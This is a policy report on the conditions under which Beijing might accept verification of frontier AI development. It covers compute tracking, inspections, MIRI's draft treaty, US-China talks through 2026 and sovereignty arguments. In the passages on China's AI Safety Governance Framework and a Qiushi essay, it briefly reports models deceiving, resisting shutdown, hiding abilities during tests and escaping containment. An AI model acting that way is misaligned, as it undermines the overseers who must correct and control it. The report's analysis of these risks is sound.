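# Conditions under which Beijing might accept verification of frontier AI development

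## What verifying frontier AI development would involve

Verifying frontier AI development means checking, without relying on a government's word, that a country's most advanced AI work follows rules the country has accepted. No agreement yet lets one state check another in this way. An agreement without China would achieve little, because most of the leading developers are in China and the United States. This report examines the conditions, if any, under which the Chinese leadership would accept such checking.

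"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and to the work of building them. Developers train these models on thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks or months in large data centres. The computing power this takes, called "compute", is counted in chips or in arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Chips are usually counted in "H100-equivalents", where one H100-equivalent is hardware as fast as one H100, a processor from the American company Nvidia. Most proposals for verification start with compute because AI chips, as expensive physical objects made in a handful of factories, are easier to track than algorithms, which fit on a memory stick.

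*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Verification therefore differs from transparency, dialogue and domestic regulation. A company may publish a safety report, but a reader abroad cannot tell whether it is true. Dialogue between officials may clear up misunderstandings, but it does not oblige anyone to show anything. Domestic regulation comes closer, since a national regulator may inspect a developer very thoroughly. However, a foreign government learns only what that regulator chooses to share.

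### Why check rather than trust

Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed not to train models above a certain size. Each would give up the military and commercial advantages a larger model might bring, and if one cheated undetected, it alone would gain them. Fear of this may do more harm than the temptation to cheat, because it gives even a government that would rather comply a reason to break the agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) base their case for verification on this fear in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. They argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. For some risks, one-sided restraint would also do little for safety, because one careless developer elsewhere could still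 cause the damage.

The argument depends on neither side being able to control frontier AI development alone. Scher and Thiergart concede that domestic regulation could be enough for Washington, at least for a while, if export controls on chips and very strong model security preserved the American lead.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: confirming that the AI work a state declares is what the state says it is, and confirming that there is no undeclared work elsewhere. The first resembles an audit and the second a search, and few tools are good at both. Completing both tasks would not establish whether the rule itself is worthwhile, since a model may be dangerous even if an inspector confirms that it took fewer operations to train than a treaty allows.

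### A ladder of measures

Checks differ in intrusiveness, meaning how much they reveal beyond the fact being checked and how much access to people, sites or systems they need. The checks below are roughly ordered by intrusiveness, and some overlap.

**Incident notices** are warnings from one government to another that an AI system has done something dangerous. The recipient checks nothing at this stage. It learns that the incident happened and perhaps whose model was at fault, which may embarrass the sender but reveals little else. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such notices. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about its own models. However, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements leave open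 who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

A **declaration** is a state's formal report of its facilities, chips, models or incidents. It still relies on the state's word, but it gives other governments specific claims to check, and a false entry can itself count as a breach. Declaring chips has a drawback for the state, because a list of their number and locations also reveals its industrial strength and the sites an enemy might want to bomb.

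**National technical means** are a state's own remote ways of checking others, such as satellites and signals intelligence, and they don't require the other state's permission. Satellites find data centres largely by their cooling equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, work out where that method fails. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers could belong to a hospital or a hotel, and at 100, the installation fits inside a 12-metre container. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below. Those results assume no deliberate concealment. If a state does try to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret ones of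 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even a perfect photograph shows only that a data centre exists, not what its chips are computing. Intelligence agencies can learn more by hacking or recruiting informants, which also needs no consent but is intrusive.

In **third-party testing**, an outside body, such as another country's AI safety institute or an international laboratory, examines whether a model has dangerous abilities. Scher and Thiergart see difficulties in confirming that the tested model is the one the developer actually uses, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and ensuring that the test measures what it claims to measure. Secure areas inside chips could restrict the test to code that both sides have approved, without either seeing the other's sensitive data, though present chips may not withstand attack by a determined state. Even a well-protected test reveals the model's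 abilities and weaknesses, and a careless one could expose the model itself.

**Proofs from chips or cryptography.** The owner's hardware produces evidence about where it is or what it has been running, and the other side checks it remotely. In one version, a chip answers signals from trusted servers, and the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this technique as novel and "not invasive", so it is arguably less intrusive than testing a model. Other versions need monitoring devices on the cables between chips, or a record of everything the chips have run, which brings the verifier closer to the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent most such devices until substantial further research is done.

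**On-site inspection.** Foreign or international inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and compare them with the declaration. The method is old, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes it as currently deployable, but notes that visits are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous coverage. Inspectors also see the building's layout, suppliers, security arrangements and possibly other customers' equipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* accordingly rates physical visits as invasive, and video inspection as relatively invasive, but only during setup.

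**Permanent monitoring** keeps inspectors, cameras or sensors at the site. They can check continuously that chips have not moved and, with enough access, that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. They also reveal when a big project starts, how long it lasts and when it goes wrong. Permanent monitoring does not have to include access to the buildings. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the perimeter of former missile factories for up to thirteen years. They could weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles, but could not enter the factories.

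Whistleblower programmes need no new technology or foreign visitors, and Baker and colleagues count them among the measures closest to ready. But the state has to promise not to punish its own citizens for telling foreigners about secret projects, which some governments might find harder to accept than monitoring by camera.

### Technical tools or physical access

How intrusive verification must be depends partly on how soon the parties want an agreement. Scher and Thiergart's central finding is that most of the technical methods they surveyed are not ready, but that physical access can often substitute for them. For instance, to establish where chips are, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Chips that report their own location would make those visits unnecessary and might reveal only a general area, but they need better protection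 against tampering, because anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its position. An agreement this year would therefore require inspectors, which gives a government that dislikes them a reason to fund research into the alternatives.

Waiting until the technical tools for verification are ready could make hidden sites much harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability threefold every year. If that trend continued, a training run that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two, even with the same chips. By then it would be well below the size that satellites can reliably find.

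### A draft at the top of the ladder

The same work, which came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025, includes a full draft treaty. MIRI is an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until someone knows how to build it safely. The draft is an example of verification designed with certainty as the first priority.

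The draft bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need prior approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. The ceiling is low. By the draft's own figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, three times the limit, for its V3 model. To stop people from getting round the ceiling with unmonitored hardware, a separate rule requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost around $500,000 in 2025) to sit in a declared and monitored facility. An undeclared cluster just within that limit would be a poor way to break the ban, because sixteen H100s running at a realistic pace would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

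The draft uses nearly every rung of the ladder at once. Governments have 120 days to gather their larger clusters into declared sites and submit a register of chips, with locations and, where available, serial numbers. They must update the register every 90 days. Monitors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Declared sites accept continuous checks on how the chips are used, at first with inspectors on site. A run in the middle band cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and relies on interviews with researchers and intelligence work to verify compliance.

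A joint technical body collects declarations and inspection results, but it must pass everything unfiltered to Washington and Beijing, and each also runs its own verification effort with its own intelligence services. Neither government therefore has to trust a common inspectorate. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they designed the draft around that suspicion. One weakness is that inspecting a suspected secret site requires a consensus of the executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, so as drafted either could block an inspection of its own territory.

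Scher and colleagues write that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign an agreement like MIRI's draft. They acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, and suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency. The draft is severe, but other proposals also involve foreign access. Seven of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. Their comparison covers only technical feasibility, and they acknowledge that sovereignty, law and commerce may constrain verification before technical limits do.

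### Who speaks for Beijing

"Beijing" is a risky shorthand because people abroad may cite either a decision of the Communist Party's Central Committee or a newspaper column as the view of "China", though the two differ greatly in strength as evidence.

The Party leadership would decide whether to accept verification. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, finds that the most authoritative texts are those that leaders approve collectively after long bargaining, such as Party Congress reports, five-year plans and Central Committee communiqués. Leaders argue in restricted internal channels and announce the outcome in public, often through a fixed phrase, or *tifa*, which officials then repeat word for word. A new phrase about verification in one of these texts would be strong evidence of a change in policy, but public silence is weak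 evidence either way because leaders may still be debating the question internally.

The foreign ministry states China's official position and led its delegation to the 2024 AI talks with the United States, but other agencies also take part in AI diplomacy. The rest of the delegation came from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the cyberspace regulator and the Party's foreign affairs commission, according to Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* In September 2026, a commerce ministry spokesperson announced the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

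The Cyberspace Administration of China wrote most of the country's binding AI rules and enforces them. It is also a Party organ, and CSET's translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* gives its other name as the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Its statements are authoritative on what developers must do in China, but much less so on what China would concede in a treaty. The Ministry of State Security, which handles civilian intelligence and counter-espionage, is not on Sheehan's list. Its absence does not mean it lacks influence, and it would presumably have considerable say over foreigners' access to Chinese data centres.

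The authority of a statement in state media depends on whom it represents. According to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), an editorial in the *People's Daily* is highly authoritative because the paper represents the Central Committee. Its commentaries under the pen name "Zhong Sheng" are less authoritative, though specialists have disagreed about how much less. The *Global Times*, which foreign reporters often quote, is a commercial paper whose own opinions do not commit anyone to a position, but a ministry's statement is just as authoritative when printed there as elsewhere. The paper's editorials can still indicate the domestic pressure on the government and how much public debate it allows.

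Scholars who publish under their own names do not speak for the state either, but some advise it. Researchers at the Central Party School and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences write internal reports for the leadership, which sometimes adopts ideas from below. Wang traces Xi Jinping's 2016 call for a "world-class military" to air force theorists who had been writing about a "world-class air force" several years before. Many other ideas were presumably never adopted. A published argument for inspections by a Chinese academic is evidence that the subject is open for discussion, but not that anyone in power agrees.

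## What Beijing has said and agreed to up to December 2026

By early December 2026, China had agreed to hold talks with the United States about AI and to set up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. There was no public sign that it had agreed to let anyone abroad check its AI development. But Chinese leaders had often spoken about the danger of AI escaping human control, and foreign advocates of an agreement quote those remarks as encouragement. The strongest evidence is a commitment that both governments have confirmed. An official statement gives China's position but is not a promise to another country, and an essay or a scholar's proposal at best indicates what people near the government are considering.

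### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The talks lapsed after the US administration changed. The Asia Society attributes this mainly to the choice of generalist diplomats, who had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over them.

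In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 the Asia Society still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks' contribution to it is uncertain. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the talks with producing the Lima statement, but a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* writes that they produced no meaningful progress.

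The Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons is a weak precedent for verification because Beijing could accept it without disclosing anything. The statement included no procedure for checking compliance, and one would be hard to devise. To learn whether a person or a program makes the final decision, outsiders would have to examine command systems that nuclear states guard closely.

### Beijing, May 2026

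The US and Chinese governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue, but it gave no details of the agenda. The Asia Society points out that Washington issued no equivalent formal statement.

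The American descriptions were informal and did not quite match. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", as reported in The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Asked which guardrails, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the narrower aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. Each government could pursue that aim by tightening security at its own companies, without opening them to inspection by the other.

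Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest. China's commerce ministry did not announce a first session until 24 September, and Global Times reported that the session took place during the eighth round of US-China trade consultations.

### Washington, September 2026

Xi was in Washington that same week for a three-day summit. He urged that AI stay "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On 26 September, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and continue the dialogue, with another session in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI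 safety* (2026), which called the summit's steps incremental.

The incident channel is the firmest AI commitment China has made to the United States, since both governments confirmed it in writing and it involves doing something new. It is also the least intrusive kind of measure, and nothing in the public statements gives the recipient of a warning a right to investigate. The channel may not be working yet. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

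A smaller claim from the same summit is a reason for caution about American accounts of what Xi has accepted. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese officials have kept calling it AI. Two days later, the foreign ministry used that term when it described dialogue with Washington as an "important pathway" for developing the technology, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

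### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the mood was warm but disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. According to several headlines, the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI.

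The wording comes from Trump, who told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also told Fox News that both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules, as summarised in News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). Yet he had told the APEC gathering that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI.

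Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account published by the state news agency Xinhua, does not mention guardrails. According to Xinhua, Xi proposed that the two countries strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The only agreement Xinhua reports between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

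The accounts also differ on military AI. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying the rule at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to the launch of a "major military operation". The narrower version would leave both armed forces free to automate almost everything short of starting a major attack. Xinhua's account mentions neither version. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that, more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

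Beijing has therefore not confirmed an agreement on minimum guardrails. The two men may well have agreed in conversation that some safeguards are desirable, and leaving a point out of a Chinese summary does not amount to denying it. The Americans may also have taken Xi's general remark about human control as agreement to something more specific. But there is no published text and no definition, so there is not yet a rule that anyone could verify.

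It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. The White House had said that the two sides would meet "by November" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", which would have been their most technical exchange so far. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor any report of Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a session, and neither government appears to have announced one by early December. Officials may have met without publicity, or the two governments may have treated the leaders' own conversation as a substitute for the session.

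### What officials have said about the danger

Xi gave his fullest recent statement on AI risk on 17 July 2026, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo updated in October, quotes him as saying that with AI advancing so fast, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

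In the speech, Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. "Technological monitoring" more likely means domestic supervision of AI companies than verification between countries. Most of the list consists of things a government does at home, and in the passage MIRI quotes, Xi does not suggest that one country would monitor another. An international reading is possible because he also asked for "a consensus-based global governance framework", but these are separate excerpts that MIRI placed side by side in its memo, which does not show that Xi connected them.

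An earlier Chinese statement has the same ambiguity. In 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that "we need to strengthen the detection and evaluation" of AI throughout its life cycle, so that people could press a stop button at critical moments. "We" might mean each government separately or all of them together. In the part of his statement that MIRI reproduces, Zhang did not say who would evaluate Chinese models.

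In an essay published over the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2026, the state security minister listed six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. His views matter for verification because his ministry would probably have a say over foreign inspectors. An official who believes that AI could endanger the regime has a strong reason to want it controlled, but an equally strong reason to want the Party to control it and to keep foreign intelligence services away from the systems. The essay is better evidence that the security services take AI seriously than that they would welcome outside help with it.

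On 14 September, the authorities released AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. It updates China's official classification of AI risks and recommends technical and administrative countermeasures. It discusses loss of control in some detail. MIRI quotes a passage on AI's "self-accelerating trend", which includes recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build better AI. The committee wrote that whether this trend could outrun human control "demands attention and vigilance". It also listed disobedience and deception by models as risks, and covered industry reports of models resisting shutdown, hiding their abilities during tests and breaking out of containment.

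Many Western researchers worry about these same dangers, so Chinese and American negotiators would not have to begin by arguing over whether they exist. The two sides could still disagree about who should deal with them. Neither the passages that MIRI quotes from the framework nor the foreign ministry's summary of it mentions a role for foreign monitors, though a government would be unlikely to make such a concession through a standards committee.

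In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published a starker warning. The essay argued that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes it easier for Chinese officials to discuss the subject in public, but it does not commit the government to a remedy. A reader it persuaded could just as easily conclude that China needs stricter domestic control as that it needs a treaty.

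Wang's account of how the Party announces its decisions also suggests searching these statements for a phrase that leaders repeat. Xi said in Shanghai that AI must always be under human control, and he used nearly the same words in Washington and Shenzhen. No comparable phrase about verification, inspection or international monitoring recurs. This is consistent with the leadership having settled on a goal without announcing how countries would assure each other that they were meeting it.

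### The reply to calls for a slowdown

By September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, had proposed pacing frontier development, and other American technology leaders had also called for a slowdown. A reporter asked the foreign ministry about these calls on 15 September, and Xinhua published the answer from the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, in *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

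Guo named neither Amodei nor Anthropic in the published remarks. He said the speed of AI development made it all the more important to adjust regulation and strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". He pointed to China's laws, ethical rules and newly released framework. He added that no single country or enterprise could develop effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for global governance.

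A day earlier, Rao had reported that Beijing was dismissing American calls to slow down. Guo's answer was softer. He accepted that AI might get out of control and did not explicitly reject slower development. But he answered a question about pace by talking about regulation, which amounts to politely declining the proposal. His remark about single countries and enterprises also reads as an objection to an American company setting the agenda.

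Guo said nothing about foreign monitoring. A mutual slowdown is hard to trust without monitoring, so a government that took the proposal seriously would soon have had to consider it. His answer therefore cannot show how Beijing would respond if another government, instead of a company, proposed a slowdown with verification.

### Promising signals or cover for complaints

MIRI's memo presents the statements as evidence that Chinese officials and prominent figures want to coordinate on AI. Its case rests partly on the seniority of the people quoted, including Xi, Premier Li Qiang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". The memo also notes that in 2023 the foreign ministry supported discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI, and that Chinese leaders have renewed the call for a global framework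 several times since. Finally, it cites scientists such as Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, who have spoken of existential risk and help to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

The memo shows that concern about loss of control has reached China's top leadership. Its evidence on what Beijing would accept is weaker. It mixes statements by the president with a scientist's signature on an open letter, which does not bind Beijing. It also omits Guo's reply of 15 September, although it includes the framework from the day before. The ministry's support for an international institution is the closest thing in the collection to an opening for verification. But the ministry supports only discussing a body whose powers nobody has specified, and Beijing could want common rules while still refusing to let anyone check its compliance.

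The contributor to ChinaFile reports that critics of the talks are much more pessimistic. They argue that Beijing has long dissembled, both in arms control and in communication between the two militaries, and they expect it to use talks on AI as cover for objecting to American export controls on chips. If they are right, Chinese statements about risk are mainly a way to get American officials to the talks, and Beijing would never actually offer verification. The contributor concedes that the critics may have a point, but answers that China has paid more attention to AI risk since 2024 and that the agreement reached in Lima shows limited deals are possible.

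The evidence for the critics' view is mixed. Holding the first AI session inside the trade consultations made it easy to bring up chips, but this arrangement may have been as much an American choice as a Chinese one, because Bessent leads the trade negotiations and the dialogue grew out of them. Shenzhen was a fair test because Washington had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier. Xi could have made cooperation on AI risk conditional on lifting them, but in Xinhua's account he called for cooperation without mentioning chips. The closest he came was a general request that the two sides address each other's economic concerns. Chinese negotiators may say something quite different in private.

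A lack of suitable institutions could also explain the slow progress. The Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution with both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. In China, none of the many agencies with a stake is clearly in charge of assessing frontier risks. Even officials who sincerely wanted an agreement might have nobody who could negotiate its technical terms. The Asia Society expects one or two years of work to produce a loose set of technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single arms-control treaty.

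Chinese specialists who favour cooperation have made similarly modest proposals. Before the May summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework with the United States "unrealistic", according to AI Safety in China. She suggested exchanges on how to evaluate models, joint or parallel exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. None of these proposals requires foreign inspectors in a Chinese data centre. Four months later, the two governments agreed to the last one.

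The hopeful and cynical readings of this record are hard to tell apart because Beijing has had to give up little so far by affirming human control and attending a dialogue. The incident channel could provide better evidence. If Beijing used it to warn Washington promptly about a dangerous failure in a Chinese model, it would be accepting embarrassment and perhaps exposing a weakness for the sake of safety. A government interested only in export controls would have little reason to do that.

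## Sovereignty and non-interference as grounds for refusal

People who expect Beijing to refuse verification often cite sovereignty. The term can mean **consent**, the principle that a state has only the obligations it has agreed to, or **immunity**, the principle that a state's internal affairs are closed to all outside scrutiny. Only immunity would make verification impossible.

If sovereignty means that China is bound only by what it consents to, a treaty it had freely signed would respect that sovereignty, however many inspectors the treaty allowed. Signing would itself be a mistake if sovereignty instead means immunity from outside inspection. But a government that waives immunity whenever that suits it is in practice requiring only its own consent, so immunity rules out verification only if the leadership would never waive it.

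A government might consent once, in a treaty, to admit inspectors at short notice, or it might insist on approving each visit. The second arrangement lets it refuse a visit that would expose a violation. MIRI's draft treaty has this weakness for suspected secret sites.

### How Chinese texts use the word

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty of the countries they serve and obey local laws. It also opposes using AI to spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' internal affairs. The Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, adds that suppliers should accept the host country's legal jurisdiction. On that principle, a government may examine foreign AI on its own soil, and Chinese companies abroad should expect the same treatment. The initiative also calls for AI that people can review, monitor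 and trace, but does not specify who should review it.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, twice calls for respect for national sovereignty but does not define the term. The plan also proposes sharing information about AI safety risks and building "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which countries would presumably accept each other's test results. That proposal appears in a list of ways to help developing countries, so it may not be meant for American and Chinese frontier models.

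China gave its fullest definition of "digital sovereignty" in July 2026, in a position paper submitted to a new United Nations body on the security of information technology. The ministry presented the principle as following its older one of "cyber sovereignty", according to *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026). *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) defines the term as each country's right to choose its own path of AI development and its own AI products, without having to take sides. This appears to be an official formula, since Ambassador Jia Guide had given a similar definition in Geneva two weeks earlier, as the ministry reported in *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026).

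The background helps to explain why the formula is about choice. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), a *Global Times* article, reports that in June Washington had barred non-US residents from Anthropic's most advanced models, and that the company suspended access worldwide. The phrase "equal AI sovereignty" comes from the headline and does not appear in the ministry's English text. Under the ministry's definition, a country that loses access to American models, or comes under pressure to buy them, has a complaint, but a country that has agreed to inspections does not obviously have one.

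Elsewhere in the position paper, the ministry comes close to stating the idea of consent when it writes that "no country should unilaterally impose rules on others". It mentions non-interference as a UN Charter principle that states should observe in cyberspace. Yet it also calls for global standards and a global system for testing the risks of large AI models, though Tao and Sun describe these as covering only cybersecurity risks. The ministry also objects to private companies taking over the role of states, so it might find private auditors harder to accept than government inspectors.

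Xi's Shanghai speech that month, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), does not contain the word "sovereignty". The full text also supports reading his call for "technological monitoring" as domestic, since it comes in his second point, on keeping AI secure and controllable, and he asked for a global framework only in his fourth. In the second point, Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". He was probably thinking of American export controls, but a foreign negotiator could quote the phrase against Beijing if it declared every data centre a security matter.

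The idea of immunity has less support in these texts. An article on the website China Diplomacy (2025) describes non-interference as central to the mission of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Beijing had proposed. A year later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of other countries signed its founding treaty, according to the ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). A state exercises its sovereignty when it consents to join an international organisation, though the ministry's summary doesn't mention any power of inspection.

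The official texts therefore lean towards consent, but none addresses foreigners examining AI work inside China. They mainly concern access to technology and the interests of developing countries. They therefore had no need to cover whether Beijing would ever waive immunity, and the omission does not show that it would.

### The argument for refusal

The case that sovereignty rules out inspection can be set out in four steps:

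1. Frontier AI is a core capability of the Chinese state.
2. Foreign access to a core capability is interference in internal affairs.
3. The Party does not accept interference in core matters.
4. Beijing will therefore refuse intrusive verification.

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing had no interest in jeopardising after years of narrowing the gap with American models, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). The description is plausible, since China's latest five-year plan makes AI adoption one of its main development strategies and the state security minister has described AI as a possible threat to the political regime.

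However, Su was explaining why China would reject a pause shaped by American companies, not why it would reject inspection. Dario Amodei, whose proposal prompted the remark, had said that he wanted to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible". Beijing could reject that without appealing to sovereignty. A pause would also directly limit China's AI capabilities, whereas an inspection that found no breach would leave it with the same models and chips. China would lose secrecy, but it does not keep all its frontier AI secret. Many Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, the numbers that training produces, so foreigners can already download and test them without asking permission. The sovereignty objection is much stronger for unreleased models, training methods and data centres.

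The second premise is false if sovereignty means consent, because access that China has agreed to is not interference. The premise can be true only if sovereignty means immunity, which is difficult to reconcile with the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, included in MIRI's memo. China, the United States and other governments agreed in the declaration that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". If so, developing dangerous models is not purely an internal affair. A defender of the premise could reply that the declaration recommends cooperation, which need not include inspection. A government may accept that a risk crosses borders and still insist on managing its own share of it.

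A more practical ground for refusal is that inspectors may look at more than they were invited to see. This problem arose in the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspections on Soviet territory, which offered both reassurance and opportunities for espionage. Beijing has good reason to worry about the same thing. But this is an objection to intrusiveness, so it weakens as a check reveals less, whereas an objection based on immunity would apply just as much to the mildest check.

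China's record on the third premise is mixed. It refused a second international study of the origins of COVID-19, but it lets International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work alongside its own nuclear regulators, as *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, points out. Those inspections cover civilian nuclear work, so they do not show what the Party would allow at a site it considered vital to its power.

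In 1963, Nikita Khrushchev proposed allowing three inspections a year connected with the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, while Washington asked for seven. War on the Rocks describes both figures as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. A secretive one-party state was thus willing to bargain over how much access to allow, even in a core military matter. The precedent is limited, because the two sides never agreed on a number and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive checks.

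The main flaw in the argument is that it uses "interference" in two senses. The second premise is true only if the word includes access by invitation, while the third is well supported only if it means pressure that China has not agreed to. If the word keeps one meaning throughout, at least one of these premises loses most of its support.

People who expect Beijing to refuse verification could argue more convincingly if they set sovereignty aside and said that Beijing could consent but would find the drawbacks too great. That is a prediction about how Beijing would weigh drawbacks against benefits, so different terms could change its answer. Even the sovereignty argument rules out only intrusive verification, and would still allow incident notices and perhaps declarations of chips.

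The sovereignty argument could still matter in negotiations even if it fails. A government can use it to decline a proposal without revealing whether it fears espionage, embarrassment or limits on its models. Leaders who have publicly refused on principle may also find it awkward to accept better terms later.

### The laws an inspection would meet

Even if China's leaders were willing to accept verification, they would still have to deal with the country's laws on state secrets, data security and espionage. These laws restrict companies and individuals far more than they restrict the government.

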